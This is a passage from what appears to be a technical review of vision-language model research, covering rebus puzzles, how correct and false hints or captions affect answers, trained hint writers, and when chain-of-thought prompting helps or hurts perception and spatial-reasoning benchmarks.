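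In other cases, the model identified all the parts of the puzzle but did not work out the phrase they stand for. The name "PAUL" inside the word "EIGHT" stands for "pollinate" (Paul-in-eight). Sonnet described the arrangement correctly but answered "Paul is in eight". All three models failed on "I FELL" stacked in the shape of a tower, which sounds like "Eiffel Tower" when read aloud. o3 answered "I fell down the stairs".

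In one rebus, a bee on the word "SAY" stands for Beyoncé. Both Claude models misread the word as "SHY". After a correction, Opus wrote "bee-on-say" but then answered "essay". Opus had very likely encountered Beyoncé's name before, so it seems to have failed to recall it when needed. Opus also solved a rebus for Eminem only when the prompt named the puzzle's category and theme, so it already had the necessary knowledge.

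Those two labels raised overall accuracy by 11 points for Opus, about 5 for Sonnet and less than 1 for o3, compared with explaining first. A theme such as "music and songs" narrows down the answer, which may be why these labels helped more than the skill lists in *Puzzled by Puzzles*. The prompt with labels also told the models to work through the picture's elements, positions and cultural context, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

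Accuracy with this prompt fell from 70% on puzzles in one category to 53% on those in two and 42% on those in three. Movva reads the decline as a sign that models can't coordinate several skills. But if models applied each skill correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, accuracy should fall further, to 49% with two skills and 34% with three.

### Picture puzzles in 2026

These puzzles are still hard for newer models. *Eye-Q* (Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,343 puzzles in English, Persian and Arabic with busier pictures, such as a cup of tea on a chair for "teacher". Every model was told the length of the answer. These are the results on the English puzzles.

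| Model | Basic prompt | Three solved examples | Up to three attempts | A quarter of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 44.1% | 46.5% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.0% | 44.1% | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 18.2% | 19.5% | 29.3% | 32.0% |

Revealing letters helped most, but it gives away part of the answer, so a model can sometimes complete the word without understanding the picture. Najar and colleagues argue that the remaining errors come mostly from failing to find the right cues. Their clues can't distinguish this from failing to combine the cues, since a model that recognized the tea and the chair but didn't combine the sounds of the two words would also miss "teacher".

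Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *AhaPro*. They tested 11 models on 300 Chinese and 100 English rebuses, after removing many of the easy ones. Qwen 3.8 Max led with 57.2%, followed by Kimi K3 with 48.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 27.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.5%, but both had their built-in reasoning switched off, so these scores probably understate their ability.

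The researchers gave models a short list of facts about the picture in each of 100 Chinese puzzles, and then added a cue about how to solve it. One picture shows a large character for "step" and a star with lines trailing behind it, which suggests the idiom *dà bù liú xīng*, to stride along like a shooting star. Here the facts describe the character and the star, and the cue is to turn objects and their sizes into words.

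| Model | Picture only | With facts | With facts and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 63% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 47% | 61% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 53% |

The facts helped all three models, but the cue about the method made little difference, as with the skill lists for older models. The facts reduced each model's errors by only about a quarter, from 61 to 45 for Opus. Most errors remained even when the models had the relevant details in words, which suggests that the errors came more from inference or knowledge than from perception. The picture-only scores come from earlier runs, so small differences between the columns may have other causes.

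Another experiment suggests that models have trouble finding the right idea even after they drop a wrong one. Guo and colleagues stopped Qwen 3.7 Plus on 60 puzzles where it had identified a conflict with the evidence but still had a wrong answer. When the model continued from its earlier reasoning, it kept that answer 57% of the time. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the picture, the task and a summary of the evidence and the conflict, the model kept the answer 25% of the time. But the share of correct answers rose only from 10% to 18%.

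## True, excessive and false hints about what is in the image

The hints in the picture-puzzle experiments were generally correct because they came from people or programs that had the solution. In ordinary use, hints come from a detection program, a user or another model, and they can be wrong. Their effect depends on how often they are right and how readily the model follows them.

### When a hint should help

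The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from any experiment. Suppose a hint names an answer. The model follows it with probability f and otherwise answers as it would have without it. The hint is right with probability q, and the model's unaided accuracy is d. Then

accuracy with the hint = fq + (1 − f)d

gain from the hint = f(q − d).

With f = 0.8 and an unaided accuracy of d = 0.7, a hint that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 16 points, while one that is right half the time lowers it by 16 points. A hint therefore helps only if it is right more often than the unaided model, so a hint that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one. If unaided accuracy were 95%, the hint that is right 90% of the time would lower accuracy by 4 points.

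The formula assumes that whether a model follows a hint does not depend on whether the hint is correct, or on whether the model would have answered correctly without it. A model that checked hints against the image would do better than the formula predicts. If it followed 80% of correct hints and 20% of wrong ones, even hints that are correct half the time would add 5 points. So the experiments below also test whether models can tell correct hints from wrong ones.

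### Naming the objects in a street scene

In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave object names to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. They used CODA-LM, a set of driving scenes with objects rare in training data, such as strollers and debris. The model has to describe the object inside a red rectangle. Most of the results are "GPT scores" from 1 to 100 for how closely an answer matches the reference in meaning, not percentages of correct answers.

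When the prompt listed every object class in the dataset, the overall score rose from 46.5 to 50.3. But the score fell from 48.8 to 33.1 for road signs and from 40.5 to 34.1 for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians.

The full list always includes the right name but doesn't indicate which one it is. It may still help with unfamiliar objects by supplying the word for them, such as "bollard" for the object that LLaVA, without help, called a traffic light. The model can probably name a sign already, so for signs the list mostly adds wrong alternatives.

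A shorter list worked better. Hu and colleagues trained a detector on CODA-LM's training images and added the three classes that best matched some part of the picture, which raised the overall score to 55.8. As with PromptCap's captions, the extra information came from a second system.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of detected names from one to nine, this time measuring accuracy. Longer lists contained the right name more often, and LLaVA's answers matched a listed name more often. But its accuracy peaked at one to three names and then gradually fell. Hu and colleagues call the rate of matching answers the "trust rate" and conclude that the model prefers their hints. Part of the rise in this rate is automatic, though, because a longer list is easier to match by chance.

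To cover lists, the formula needs another term, s, for the probability that the model picks the right name from a list that contains it. Accuracy becomes fqs + (1 − f)d. Adding names raises q but lowers s. For example, a single name might be right 60% of the time, while a list of nine includes the right name 90% of the time. If the model picks the right name from those lists only 60% of the time, following the longer list gives the right answer 54% of the time.

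The hints also added less when the model was already doing well. Hu and colleagues built a separate module that adjusts the visual tokens to make rare objects easier to recognise. With this module, hints raised LLaVA's score from 70.2 to 72.8, a gain of 2.6, compared with 9.3 without it. The formula predicts a smaller gain as unaided accuracy rises, although these figures are scores, not accuracies.

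### Hints that only restate the question

A hint can change answers even if it contains no information about the image. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, asked models whether a claim such as "the cup is left of the bowl" was true of a photograph. They used 48 pairs of photographs, and in each pair the claim was true of one and false of the other.

Some prompts included a hint that restated the claim in three labelled fields: subject=cup; relation=left of; reference=bowl. This "preserving" hint kept each object in the role it had in the question. A "swapped" hint exchanged the two objects, putting the bowl left of the cup. The prompt said that the hint described the wording of the question, "not facts about the image", and might be inaccurate. It also instructed the model to judge the question and not the hint, so a model that followed the instructions would have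 ignored both versions.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Change with preserving hint | Change with swapped hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.5% | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.7% | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 53.7% | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7% | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 24.2% | +19.5 | +16.5 |

Qwen3 scored 5 points higher with the preserving hint than with the swapped one. The first column shows that the whole gap came from the harm done by the swapped hint. The preserving hint had no measurable effect, so the gap is not evidence that a correct hint helps. On a second set of 48 images, the preserving hint lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 1.4 points and the swapped hint lowered it by 10.6.

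Llama's large gains came mostly from following the required format more often. Without a hint, 55% of its replies were not in that format and counted as wrong. With hints, this fell to 18–24%. Among the replies in the correct format, accuracy was about 54% without a hint and 51–56% with one, both close to guessing.

Qwen3 made errors when given swapped hints, but it didn't adopt the swapped arrangement. For each image in the second set, Ma and colleagues asked about two opposing claims, such as "the cup is left of the bowl" and "the bowl is left of the cup". With swapped hints in the usual field order, Qwen3 rejected both claims 49 times out of 96, up from 19. It never got both answers backwards. The mismatch between hint and question seems to have led it to answer "no" to true claims.

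Clearer wording did not reliably help. When the hint was an ordinary sentence, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini always correctly judged, without an image, whether it agreed with the claim. But on the visual questions, changing the hint from fields to a sentence raised Qwen3's accuracy by 15 points for one hint that agreed with the claim and lowered it by 21 points for one that contradicted it. This fits the mismatch explanation, since clearer wording also makes a contradiction more obvious.

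Changing the question helped somewhat more. Ma and colleagues asked where the cup was relative to the bowl, with "left" and "right" as the options, instead of asking whether a claim was true. With one of the hints, this change corrected 26 of Qwen3's 192 judgments and made no correct ones wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, it corrected 55 judgments and made 22 correct ones wrong. Both models still answered this version of the question better without a hint.

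The study did not test a neutral hint of the same length, so some of the changes from the first column may come from the added text itself. Comparing preserving and swapped hints avoids this problem because both contain the same words.

### When false text overrides the image

A question can contain a false hint without looking like one. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope that asks four questions about each image. For a photograph of a baseball game with no baseball cap in it, the questions are:

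1. Does the image contain a baseball bat? (It does.)
2. Is a statue present in the image? (It isn't, and nothing suggests one.)
3. Does the image contain a baseball cap? (It doesn't, but one would be expected.)
4. What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?

The fourth question presupposes that there is a cap. The correct response is to point out that there isn't one, and a language model judges whether the reply does so. Khayatan and colleagues found plausible but absent objects by calculating which objects tend to appear together. The table covers about 3,000 images.

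| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Rejects the false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

The difference between the last two columns is a lower bound on how often a model accepted a false statement that it could reject when asked directly. Qwen2.5-VL did this for at least 17% of images and LLaVA for at least 48%, and a failure to recognize what is in the image can't explain those cases.

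The two question types, however, differ in more than the presupposition. Yes-or-no questions include "no" as a possible answer, and random guessing gets half of them right, whereas a question about a logo leads the model to name one. The labels may also contain errors, because Khayatan and colleagues used detection models to confirm that objects were absent. Neither these differences nor label errors seem likely to explain LLaVA's 6.3%.

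Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested more direct contradictions, mostly on spatial and counting questions. For the "Wrong-Caption" test, they put a false statement in front of the question. If the question is how many chairs are in the image, the caption might be "This is an image with five chairs", where five is a wrong option picked at random. For "Wrong-Think", they put the false statement at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there. (A model can also mislead itself with a sentence it wrote unprompted, which a later section covers.)

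Both kinds of false text substantially lowered the accuracy of five open reasoning models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The false content, rather than the added text itself, was fairly clearly the cause. In the control conditions, an uninformative caption ("This is an image.") changed accuracy very little, and a caption containing the right answer raised it substantially.

Zhao and colleagues then added a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong". It reduced both the harm from false captions and the benefit from true ones. In the formula, the disclaimer lowered f, which shrinks both gains and losses. If the disclaimer had led the models to check the captions against the image, they would have kept most of the benefit from true captions. Instead, they seem to have relied less on captions in general, without getting much better at distinguishing true ones from false ones.

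Because a multiple-choice test forces a confused model to pick an answer, Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure". With a false caption, the five models chose this option on average for 0.3% to 10% of questions, and their accuracy fell slightly further. The false captions mostly misled the models rather than leaving them undecided.

A model given false text can still use information from the image, though. For two models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, false text at the start of the reasoning pushed the probability of the right option close to zero. Adding "But I think" after that text restored much of the probability.

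The main accuracy results appear only as graphs, but a smaller experiment gives exact figures for the effect of false text. Models had to draw a box around an object that matched a description, and were given a false caption that placed an object on the wrong side of the image. The overlap between the model's box and the correct one fell by 2% to 52%, depending on the model. Video-R1 was the most affected. In one case, its box covered much of the right half of a picture when the girl in the description was on the left. Its box moved in the false direction 70% of the time. For other models the rate was as low as 26%, which could be largely chance because the measure counts any shift in that direction, however small.

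The commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open models, and a disclaimer often brought them close to their normal scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on every dataset. The commercial models often detected the conflict between caption and image, but some then reinterpreted the image to fit the caption, for example by treating a cooler as a "bucket". The comparison somewhat favours the commercial models. Zhao and colleagues left out replies in which these models gave no answer. For Wrong-Think, they inserted the false reasoning directly into the open models' output but could only instruct the commercial models to begin with it.

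Training can reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with captions, some true and some false. Its accuracy with false captions then approached its normal level. They included true captions because a model trained only on false ones could learn to reject every caption without using the image. The training helped less when the false statement was in the model's own reasoning.

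### Warnings about likely mistakes

A hint can warn the model about a mistake it is likely to make, rather than state a fact about the image. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write such warnings for larger ones.

The idea depends on mistakes being predictable. Hou and colleagues sorted the errors of three commercial models on A-OKVQA into 12 types, such as counting or spatial relations. When two models got the same question wrong, their errors were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time. A small classifier could also predict fairly well whether a model would fail from the image and question alone.

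They trained the hint writer in three steps:

1. The three commercial models answered about 17,000 training questions, three times each, to show which ones they consistently got right or wrong.
2. GPT-5 received each question with its correct answer and the model's reply, and wrote a hint. A second GPT-5 call edited out anything that gave the answer away. The commercial model then tried the question again with the hint, for up to three rounds.
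3. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, learned to write similar hints from the image and question alone. It first imitated the hints that had worked. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for correcting an error, 0 for leaving a right answer right, −1 for spoiling one, and −0.5 for leaving an error uncorrected.

In one test question, three people sit in a vehicle marked "Scarborough Fire Dept", and the model has to say who they are. Claude 4.5 Haiku at first answered "firefighters". It correctly answered "visitors" after receiving a hint to check whether the people wore uniforms and helmets or "just casual summer clothes and sunglasses", and to focus on them instead of the truck's branding.

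The table shows accuracy on 1,145 A-OKVQA questions that the hint writer had not trained on.

| What the prompt adds | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| A CoT instruction | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| A checklist of all 12 error types | 75.6% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| The actual error type (oracle), or CoT if there was no error | 76.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
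| A hint from the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B | 79.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| A hint from the trained Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.3% | 90.6% | 88.1% |

The trained writer added 4 to 8 points, far more than any of the simpler hints. The checklist was the same for every question, so it couldn't refer to anything in a particular picture.

The failure of the oracle hint is more surprising. GPT-5 chose the error type after seeing the right answer and the model's mistake, and the prompt included this hint only when the model had been wrong, so its presence was a sign that the first answer was wrong. Yet it corrected only 7% of Claude's errors, compared with 26% for an ordinary CoT instruction. It corrected about a third of the other two models' errors, more than CoT but far fewer than the trained writer. A label such as "spatial relation" doesn't specify which objects to check. Lists of skills similarly did little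 for models solving rebuses.

The untrained writer produced hints specific to each picture, but they corrected no more of Claude's errors than CoT did. On 6% of questions, its hint clearly favoured one option, which was only its own guess. Training seems to have taught it which details were worth checking and when to leave a correct answer unchanged.

Hou and colleagues also report how many errors each method corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. If R is the share of wrong answers that a hint corrects and H is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

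gain = (1 − d)R − dH.

Without help, Claude got 249 questions wrong and 896 right. With the trained writer's hints, it corrected 123 of the wrong answers but got 54 of the previously right ones wrong, for a net gain of 69 questions, or 6 percentage points.

In the simple account above, R is fq and H is f(1 − q), provided the hints are equally reliable on questions the model gets right and wrong, so R and H add up to f. By this calculation, the trained writer's hints had the same effect on Claude as hints that it followed 55% of the time and that were right 89% of the time. For the untrained writer, the figures are 31% and 82%. These figures restate the results and do not test the formula, since the hints rarely name a single answer and some replies would change if one asked the question again.

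The same hints also helped models that were not used in the training, but models that already made few errors gained little. Claude 4.5 Opus's accuracy rose from 91.0% to 91.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 90.2% to 91.1%. Across 17 combinations of model and dataset, the average gain was about 1 percentage point where accuracy without hints was at least 85%, and about 6 points where it was lower.

Hou and colleagues read 40 of the hints that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Most often the hint had drawn attention to something prominent but irrelevant in the foreground. In other cases the hint was sound, but the model changed its answer anyway. Invented details were the least common cause.

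### What makes a hint fair in an evaluation

Evaluating a hint starts with checking where it came from. KeyComp's keywords couldn't reveal which caption was right, but Test-Time Hinting is harder to judge. The model that wrote its hints had no access to the test answers, but it processed the image, so the hints can contain observations that the larger model hadn't made. The phrase "casual summer clothes and sunglasses", for example, is close to a description of the picture.

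Hou and colleagues checked whether the hints leaked the answer by training small text models to pick the right option from the options and the hint. The models did no better than chance. The researchers also read 100 hints and found none that revealed the answer. These results are reassuring, but the small models were not given the question. A tougher check would measure how accurately the model under test answers from text alone, with and without the hint.

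Evaluators should also give a hint with every question, including those the model already answers correctly. If hints appear only after wrong answers, their presence signals that the answer should change, whatever their wording. The evaluator would also count the answers that hints correct but miss the correct answers that hints would turn wrong. The comparison should include a prompt with no hint and another with neutral text of the same length, and it should report unreadable replies separately. A few deliberately false hints are also useful, because a model that accepts any hint will score very well if all the hints are true.

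Whether a hint is fair also depends on the purpose of the test. A test of what one model can recognise by itself should exclude help from a second vision system. A test meant to rule out a dangerous ability could fairly include it, because someone who wants to misuse a model could easily train a hint writer too. Hou and colleagues spent about $260 on data and 11 hours on a single GPU to train theirs. An evaluator who includes a hint writer should report the result as the accuracy of the two models together.

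## Twelve tasks compared: perception against reasoning

CoT prompts mostly raised scores on charts and mathematics, and mostly lowered them on everyday photographs and cartoons. A common explanation is that written steps help reasoning but hinder perception. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea more broadly than the studies above, using 12 kinds of task, 14 ordinary VLMs and 8 reasoning models.

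### How they divided the tasks

Jin and colleagues count a task as perception if it mainly depends on making out details in the image and matching them to text, and as reasoning if it takes several steps of inference. They classified whole datasets rather than individual questions. The last column shows the average change, in percentage points, from direct answering to CoT across the 14 ordinary models, for the tasks where they report a number.

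| Group | Task | Datasets | Questions | Change with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | General mix | MME, MMStar, MMT-Bench | 600 | – |
| Perception | Reading text | TextVQA, OCRBench | 400 | – |
| Perception | Visual grounding | RefCOCO, RefCOCOg | 300 | −4.6 |
| Perception | Hallucination | HallusionBench, POPE | 500 | – |
| Perception | Outside knowledge | A-OKVQA | 200 | −3.3 |
| Perception | Counting objects | Super-CLEVR | 200 | −4.8 |
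| Reasoning | Mathematics | MathVerse | 200 | +6.1 |
| Reasoning | Science | MMMU | 200 | +2.9 |
| Reasoning | Logic | PuzzleVQA | 200 | Depends on model size |
| Reasoning | Algorithms | AlgoPuzzleVQA | 200 | Depends on model size |
| Reasoning | Spatial relations | SpatialEval | 200 | – |
| Reasoning | Several images | MUIRBench | 200 | +4.9 |

In visual grounding, the model receives a phrase such as "man in back" and must give the coordinates of a box around that person. The hallucination questions test whether the model's answers match the image.

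The direct prompt instructed the model to answer directly. The CoT prompt instructed it to think first "as an internal monologue" and then answer, and for four of the tasks it also included "Let's think step by step". Both prompts usually required the final answer inside a fixed marker, which makes the answer easier to extract.

The grounding prompts are an exception. They call for both coordinates and an option letter, although there are no options. In a printed example, InternVL3-38B gave two opposite corners of the box with CoT and an unlabelled list of four numbers without it, while the recorded answer is a corner, a width and a height. Some of the 4.6-point loss could therefore come from how the scoring software converted these formats.

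### Where the steps helped and where they hurt

Mathematics gained the most from CoT. In one problem, four angles of x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 form a straight line. With CoT, Qwen2.5-VL-72B added them up, wrote 15x/12 = 180° and correctly answered 144. When it answered directly, it chose 168. On questions about several images, models tended to describe each image and then reason over the descriptions, much as GPT-4V did with the image pairs in Winoground.

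Performance fell most on counting. Asked how many items were in a computer-drawn scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven vehicles and answered 7, but its list left out two of the nine items. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps are unnecessary or even distracting for perception tasks in general.

The loss on A-OKVQA is consistent with the results for the small 2023 models on the same dataset and with Qwen3-VL-8B's drop on OK-VQA. The printed example is the tennis question that BLIP-2 and LLaVA had answered incorrectly without answer options. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the options, chose John McEnroe with both prompts.

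These averages come from small samples. A loss of 4.8 points on 200 questions is about 10 questions per model. If CoT corrected 10 of one model's answers and made 20 others wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The average over 14 models is stronger evidence, but all 14 answered the same 200 questions, once each, at a setting that adds some randomness.

On logic and algorithm tasks, CoT tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones. But it could lead even a large model to get a question wrong that it had otherwise answered correctly. One puzzle shows the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 in a hexagon with one number missing. They seem to form pairs that add up to ten (6 and 4, 1 and 9), which makes the missing number 3. GPT-4o answered 3 without CoT. With CoT, it paired 6 with 1 and 4 with 9, found no consistent sum, decided the number must be 6, which wasn't an option, and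 finally answered 8.

### What training for reasoning added

Jin and colleagues also compared five open reasoning models and one commercial one with the ordinary models they were built from. The open models, which included versions of VL-Rethinker and MM-Eureka (both built on Qwen2.5-VL), gained little on average across the tasks. The commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved consistently on the reasoning tasks. On the algorithmic puzzles it gained 24.7 points, or about 49 more correct answers out of 200, which is far too many to be luck.

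Jin and colleagues suggest that the open models gained so little because their training concentrated on mathematics. Developers had used reinforcement learning in which software checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. This method suits mathematics because the answers are easy to check. The explanation is plausible, but Jin and colleagues didn't test it by training a model on a broader mix of tasks, and Google's model may differ from the open ones in many other ways.

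Alibaba later used reinforcement learning on a broader mix of tasks, including reading text and visual grounding as well as mathematics (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). When preparing examples of long reasoning, the developers discarded visual mathematics problems that a text-only model could solve. Such problems might have taught Qwen3-VL to reason from the question alone.

### What the falling curve of visual reflection shows

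To find out where written reasoning goes wrong, Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini break problems into smaller questions. Some questions, such as whether two triangles are similar, required the image, while others required only calculation or inference from text. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions, and their accuracy on the full problems tracked their accuracy on these questions more closely than on the others.

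The gap may partly reflect question difficulty, because a text question was often just the last calculation in a problem. Still, the gap is consistent with a separate check of errors on the logic puzzles, where the researchers attributed over 80% to faulty reasoning about things the model had perceived correctly. Such errors are hard to classify as purely perception or purely reasoning.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* then measured how often models reflect as they reason. It cut each chain of reasoning into ten parts of equal length and had GPT-4.1 label each part for two kinds of reflection. Verbal reflection means questioning the reasoning ("Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong"), and visual reflection means questioning what is in the image ("Let me double-check the image"). In reasoning models, verbal reflection peaked around the middle, while visual reflection declined steadily from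 the start. The title refers to this pattern.

The decline is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, because GPT-4.1 was also instructed to count "actively describing" something in the image as visual reflection (for example, "There seems to be a red circle next to the box"). A model that describes the image first and then calculates will produce a falling curve even if it never questions its reading of the image. This approach may be sensible, since a model that has correctly written down the times on a station clock and a departure board can subtract them without going back to the photograph.

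The curve also measures only what the model writes. A model can draw on its visual tokens without mentioning the image, or write that it is checking the image without getting new information from it. GPT-4.1 received only the text of the reasoning, so it couldn't be used to determine whether a check had corrected anything. A later section covers the researchers' measurements of the models' internal attention to the image, along with similar measurements.

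Another experiment shows more directly that reflection can be shallow. When Jin and colleagues hid crucial parts of images behind mosaics, the reasoning models wrote more reflection of both kinds. They had apparently detected a problem, but they still rarely declined to answer. The instruction to put a final answer in a marker may have led them to guess. In one example, OpenAI's o3 did decline after zooming in on the hidden area and finding that the details were missing.

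### Thirty-six simple skills

A cleaner test of perception would use questions that need almost no reasoning. Chae, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried to build one from basic geometry in *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models*. They defined 36 skills that adults find trivial, such as comparing two lengths, recognising parallel lines or reading a label, and wrote 5,163 problems by hand.

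| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 33% | 31% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 71% |

Chae and colleagues gave the first three models a CoT prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they instead raised the thinking budget from 0 to 1,024 tokens. This budget limits how many tokens the model can use to reason before it answers.

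They conclude that CoT prompting doesn't help with these skills, which is slightly too strong for GPT-4o. It gained 2 points, or about 100 problems, which is unlikely to be luck. If CoT had switched a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, for example, the p-value would be about 0.001. Formatting probably doesn't explain the gain either, because a language model extracted and graded the answers, and its grades matched human ones on 149 of 150 problems.

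With CoT, GPT-4o's average score rose slightly, but it got worse at reading text, judging length and interpreting symbols. Putting a length into words may lose precision, since "slightly longer" is less exact than the image. In one problem, GPT-4o had to find the circle that was tangent to a green one, meaning that it just touched it. The right answer was yellow, but GPT-4o answered orange with both prompts. With CoT, it also explained why the orange circle seemed to touch the green one.

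Gemini's gain came almost entirely from the first 1,024 tokens. With a budget of 4,096 or 16,384 tokens, its score stayed within 0.3 points of the score at 1,024. A little reasoning evidently helped, even on problems chosen because they needed hardly any. But some of the gain may come from the about 940 of 5,163 problems that Chae and colleagues rated as hard, meaning that people may need up to a minute to solve them.

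### Does the division predict the effect?

The rule's apparent success comes partly from how researchers separate perception from reasoning, since a division based partly on where CoT helps will tend to predict where it helps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, divided 1,130 questions into 293 on perception and 837 on reasoning. They first had GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B answer with and without CoT, and took a clear benefit as a sign that a kind of question required reasoning. Experts then made the final decision for each question.

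Even so, the labels often did not predict whether CoT would help or hurt. The table shows the change with CoT in percentage points, leaving out five models that kept writing out their reasoning when told to answer directly.

| Model | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.0 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | −2.0 | +2.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −6.8 | +0.9 |
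| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | −4.8 | −2.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −3.1 | −4.8 |

CoT lowered perception scores for seven of the nine models, and the average change across all nine was a loss of 3 points. On reasoning questions, five models gained and four lost, and the average change was almost zero. Qwen2-VL-7B lost more on reasoning than on perception, even though its own answers had helped to define the two groups. The grouping therefore predicted losses on perception questions fairly well but did not reliably predict gains on reasoning questions.

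A task's name also doesn't always show whether it tests perception or reasoning. Jin and colleagues treat counting as perception, which makes sense for vehicles in a scene. But *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) tested counting questions that remain hard after the model has read the image correctly, such as how many different routes connect two corners of a grid. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 144 errors on small diagrams, and in 115 of them it had copied out the diagram perfectly. On the harder types of question, a higher thinking setting raised its accuracy from just under 70% to between 83% and 92%, while its average output grew from about 5,700 to 27,400 tokens. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash had stopped improving on simple geometry after about 1,000 tokens.

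A hint that named the relevant theorem or method changed accuracy by at most 8 points on seven of Liu's eight tasks. Accuracy rose 22 points on the eighth, where the hint described a procedure the model could follow step by step.

With larger grids, the difficulty moved back to perception. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 57 of 60 problems when it received the grid as text and could write a program, but only 6 when it had to read the grid from the picture and write the program in one go. The same kind of question can therefore test perception or computation, depending on the size of the diagram and the tools available.

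Some other tasks are exceptions to the rule. CoT mostly lowered scores on cartoons, even though they call for inference. GPT-4V did much better on Winoground, which mainly tests perception, when it described the images first. Charts require both perception and inference, and the early tests mostly found gains.

One apparent exception is less convincing because of how the answers were scored. Chae and colleagues also tested models on descriptions of complex geometric diagrams, a task they consider pure perception. CoT raised accuracy for four of five models, in the best case from 60% to 69%. But half the questions asked which of two statements, (i) or (ii), was correct, and the software gave credit to any reply that contained the right label. A model that discussed both statements would get the point whichever one it chose, and a CoT prompt makes such a discussion more likely.

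A better guide may be whether the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can write down correctly. The equation for the four angles qualifies, but an incomplete list of vehicles does not, and the edges of a box around a person are hard to put into words. An evaluator can check this by asking for the intermediate results separately, as Wang and colleagues did when they had models read two values from a chart before testing them on the full question.

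## Where things are: spatial questions and the cost of writing first

Spatial questions ask where things are, for example whether a cup is left of a bowl or which of two cars is closer to the camera. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the intermediate result is often already the answer, as in "the red car is closer". In those cases, writing first can help only if that statement is right more often than a direct answer would be.

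### Thirteen benchmarks

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on thirteen sets of multiple-choice questions. Some sets cover positions in a single photograph, and others cover depth, motion or several views of a scene. The CoT prompt told the model to write out its thinking and then its answer. The plain prompt told the model it was a spatial-reasoning assistant and asked it to select an option. It didn't forbid reasoning, so it is a looser baseline than a prompt that requires a direct answer.

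The table gives average accuracy over the thirteen sets for 13 of the models.

| Model | Plain prompt | CoT prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.5% | 56.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7% | 59.7% | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1% | 64.5% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.1% | 65.4% | −0.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.8% | 42.2% | −0.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.4% | 61.9% | −4.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.3% | 37.2% | −1.2 |
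| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.4% | 62.3% | −3.1 |
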